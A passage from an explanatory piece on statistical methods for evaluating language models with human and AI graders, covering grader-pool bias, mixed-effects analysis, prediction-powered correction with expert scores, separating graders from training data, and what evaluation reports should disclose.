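M is ½ for the A-trained model and −½ for the B-trained one. G is ½ for graders from A and −½ for graders from B. H is 1 if the model and the grader belong to the same pool, and 0 otherwise. The u terms vary by prompt and the v terms by grader. For instance, v₀ is a grader's generosity and v₁ is that grader's personal leaning towards one of the two models. Estimating u₃ requires several graders from each pool on each prompt.

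If we ignore the random terms, the four win rates in the example give an h of 0.35, which would raise a 50 percent win rate to 59 percent.

If the analysis treats prompts or graders as fixed, its conclusion holds only for the particular prompts or graders used, but developers want to know about other prompts and other graders from the same pools. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that leaving out either source of variation can seriously bias the results.

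In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring that the same people rated many items. They simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately worse, using real safety ratings that 123 people gave to 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored the repeated raters and 0.045 when it accounted for them. On a set of social media comments, where each group of raters had labeled a batch of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

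The term v₁ is easy to leave out, and omitting it can produce many false positives. Barr (2013) simulated experiments with the same structure in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, using 24 participants and no true interaction. Without the term, the analysis found a significant interaction in 17 percent of experiments when each participant gave 4 responses per condition, and in 40 percent when each gave 16. With the term, the rate was about 6 percent, close to the intended 5. Extra responses increased the error without the term because the analysis counted each person's stable leaning as new independent evidence with every response.

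More prompts cannot make up for too few graders. A grader's leaning is the difference between the win rates they give the two models. If leanings have a standard deviation of 12 points within each pool, then with n graders per pool and unlimited prompts, the standard error of the home advantage is 12/√(2n). With five graders per pool, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7.4 points, so an advantage of 8 points is barely distinguishable from zero. The margin falls to 5.3 points with ten graders per pool and 2.6 with forty.

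Differences in graders' general strictness do much less harm if every grader scores both models, because a strict grader then lowers both scores. These differences can be very large. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), raters scored teams' creative proposals, and differences between raters made up 54 percent of the variance.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to comparisons of many models. As a warning, it includes its first choice of random terms, which was faulty.

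### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expert ones

Experts can rarely score enough outputs to settle a close comparison. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines their scores with a much larger number of cheap ones from crowdworkers or an AI judge. Experts score a random sample of n items that also have cheap scores, and another N items have cheap scores only. The estimate is

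average cheap score on the N items − average of (cheap score − expert score) on the n items

The second average measures how much the cheap scores overshoot the experts' scores. The 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (cheap − expert) / n + variance of cheap / N)

Suppose crowdworkers prefer a new model on 62 percent of 1,000 prompts. On another 100 prompts, chosen at random, they prefer it 64 times and experts prefer it 54 times. The crowdworkers overshoot by 10 points, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 10 = 52 percent. If the crowdworkers alone preferred the new model on 15 of the 100 prompts and the experts alone did so on 5, the results are:

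| Method | Win rate (percent) | 95 percent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | 62.0 | 3.0 |
| Experts only | 54.0 | 9.8 |
| Prediction-powered | 52.0 | 9.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 52.9 | 8.0 |

The crowdworkers' result looks the most precise, but it is a precise estimate of the wrong thing. The last row uses a later refinement that gives the cheap scores less weight when they track the experts poorly:

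expert average + λ × (cheap average on the N items − cheap average on the n items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 ignores the cheap scores. The best λ here is about 0.57.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives a formula for what the cheap scores are worth with a tuned weight:

effective number of expert scores = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

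T is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between cheap and expert scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.36 and T is 1,100, so the 100 expert scores combined with the cheap scores are about as informative as 150 expert scores alone. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the cheap scores if ρ² is below 0.2.

Some AI judges would fall short of that on everyday preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.3 percent of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If each side wins half the time, ρ² is only about 0.13, and adding the AI's judgments would make 100 human votes as informative as at most 116.

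Arawjo also tested the correction on real data. Six AI judges scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, their average score agreed with human raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would accept. The AI scores differed significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.00019), but not after correction (p = 0.31). Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference either. The false difference arose because the judges overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, errors too small to lower the kappa much.

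High agreement can even increase the risk of false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small systematic error stands out more when the judge makes little random error.

### When the correction fails

Experts must score a random sample of the items. If the experts in the example reviewed only prompts where the crowdworkers preferred the new model, they would overturn 15 of 64 verdicts, or 23 percent, and the corrected win rate would drop to 39 percent. A medical adjudication committee that reviews only reported events creates a similar distortion.

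The judge must not have learned from the items used for the correction. Arawjo counts even informal changes as learning, such as rewording the judge's prompt after looking at a few disagreements, because the judge will then seem more accurate on those items than on others. Very small samples are also unreliable, so Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored items per model and treats 15 as the minimum.

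A correction also goes out of date as training continues, so each version of the model needs its own expert scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one model's rating from its own training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are not comparable, but the ratings moved in opposite directions, so a correction estimated at step 320 would not have accounted for the later decline.

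*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods also require sampling that does not depend on the votes. Leaderboards that use earlier votes to pick the next pair of models break this assumption, and the paper develops a method that allows such sampling.

Even when everything works, any bias that the experts share with the crowdworkers will remain.

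### Keeping the evaluation out of training

In its early projects, OpenAI added evaluation comparisons to the training data, which made sense when labels were scarce. Choosing between versions of a model by their scores, such as those on Chatbot Arena, also fits the model to its graders. To keep the final evaluation independent, a developer can have one group of graders guide development and another score only the finished model.

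*PsyEvo*, a counseling system described by Yan, Xu and colleagues (October 2026), uses different models for training feedback and evaluation. The system keeps learning while it talks to clients. A Qwen model compares its possible replies and provides the feedback it learns from, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores the completed conversations for reporting only. PsyEvo scored 7.68 overall, compared with 7.03 for the Qwen model it is built on.

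This arrangement keeps the reported scores out of training and prevents the training judge from grading the system it helped train. But the researchers chose the outside judge, another AI model played the clients, and Gemini may share some of Qwen's biases. A Gemini judge might also be expected to favor Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system's closest general-purpose competitor at 7.36, which would work against the system.

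Graders, like test questions, become less useful for independent evaluation as they are reused. Once their scores have entered the training data or decided which version is kept, they are in effect labelers. An evaluator can then move them to the labeling team and recruit replacements.

Replacement graders may be stricter than the original ones, which would make earlier and later scores hard to compare. To measure the difference, both groups can score the same saved outputs from the trained model and the baseline. If the trained model's lead over the baseline is smaller with the new graders, the model may have adapted to the old ones, although the new graders may simply have different preferences. With AI judges, replacement mostly means rescoring saved outputs, ideally with judges from several model families.

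### Fixing the analysis in advance

Even with independent grades, the developer still makes choices such as how to count ties, whether to adjust for length, which graders to exclude and when to stop collecting votes. A developer who tries several reasonable options and reports the best one will overstate the gain. Writing down the choices before anyone sees the scores prevents this.

Such choices can matter a lot. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4 percent of the time. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs. They also dropped a fifth family, whose judge called 88.5 percent of comparisons ties, under exclusion rules they had set before calculating any family preference.

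*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* followed a fixed plan to test whether each of its two judges was better at spotting faulty programs written by its own model. The average benefit, calculated like the home advantage above, was 3.7 points, with an interval of about 0.7 to 6.7. Neither judge's benefit was distinguishable from zero on its own, and the researchers drew no conclusion about either judge. Without the plan, they might have been tempted to report only the judge with the larger figure.

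### What to disclose

Arawjo's checklist for studies with AI judges asks for the judge's exact version and prompt, the way researchers sampled items for human scoring, and the correlation between judge and human scores. For a model trained on feedback, readers also need to know how the labelers and graders are related. A report should state:

- how many labelers and graders took part, who recruited and screened them, and how many people did both jobs
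- the full instructions or rubrics for each group, with any differences
- whether any grader's earlier scores entered training or helped choose between versions
- what graders knew about the source of the outputs, and how often they guessed it
- how many items each grader scored, how the evaluator chose the items, and the win rate for each pool separately
- for AI judges, any relation to the models that supplied training data or rewards
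- who paid the graders, and who could stop publication
- when the researchers fixed the analysis, and what they changed afterwards
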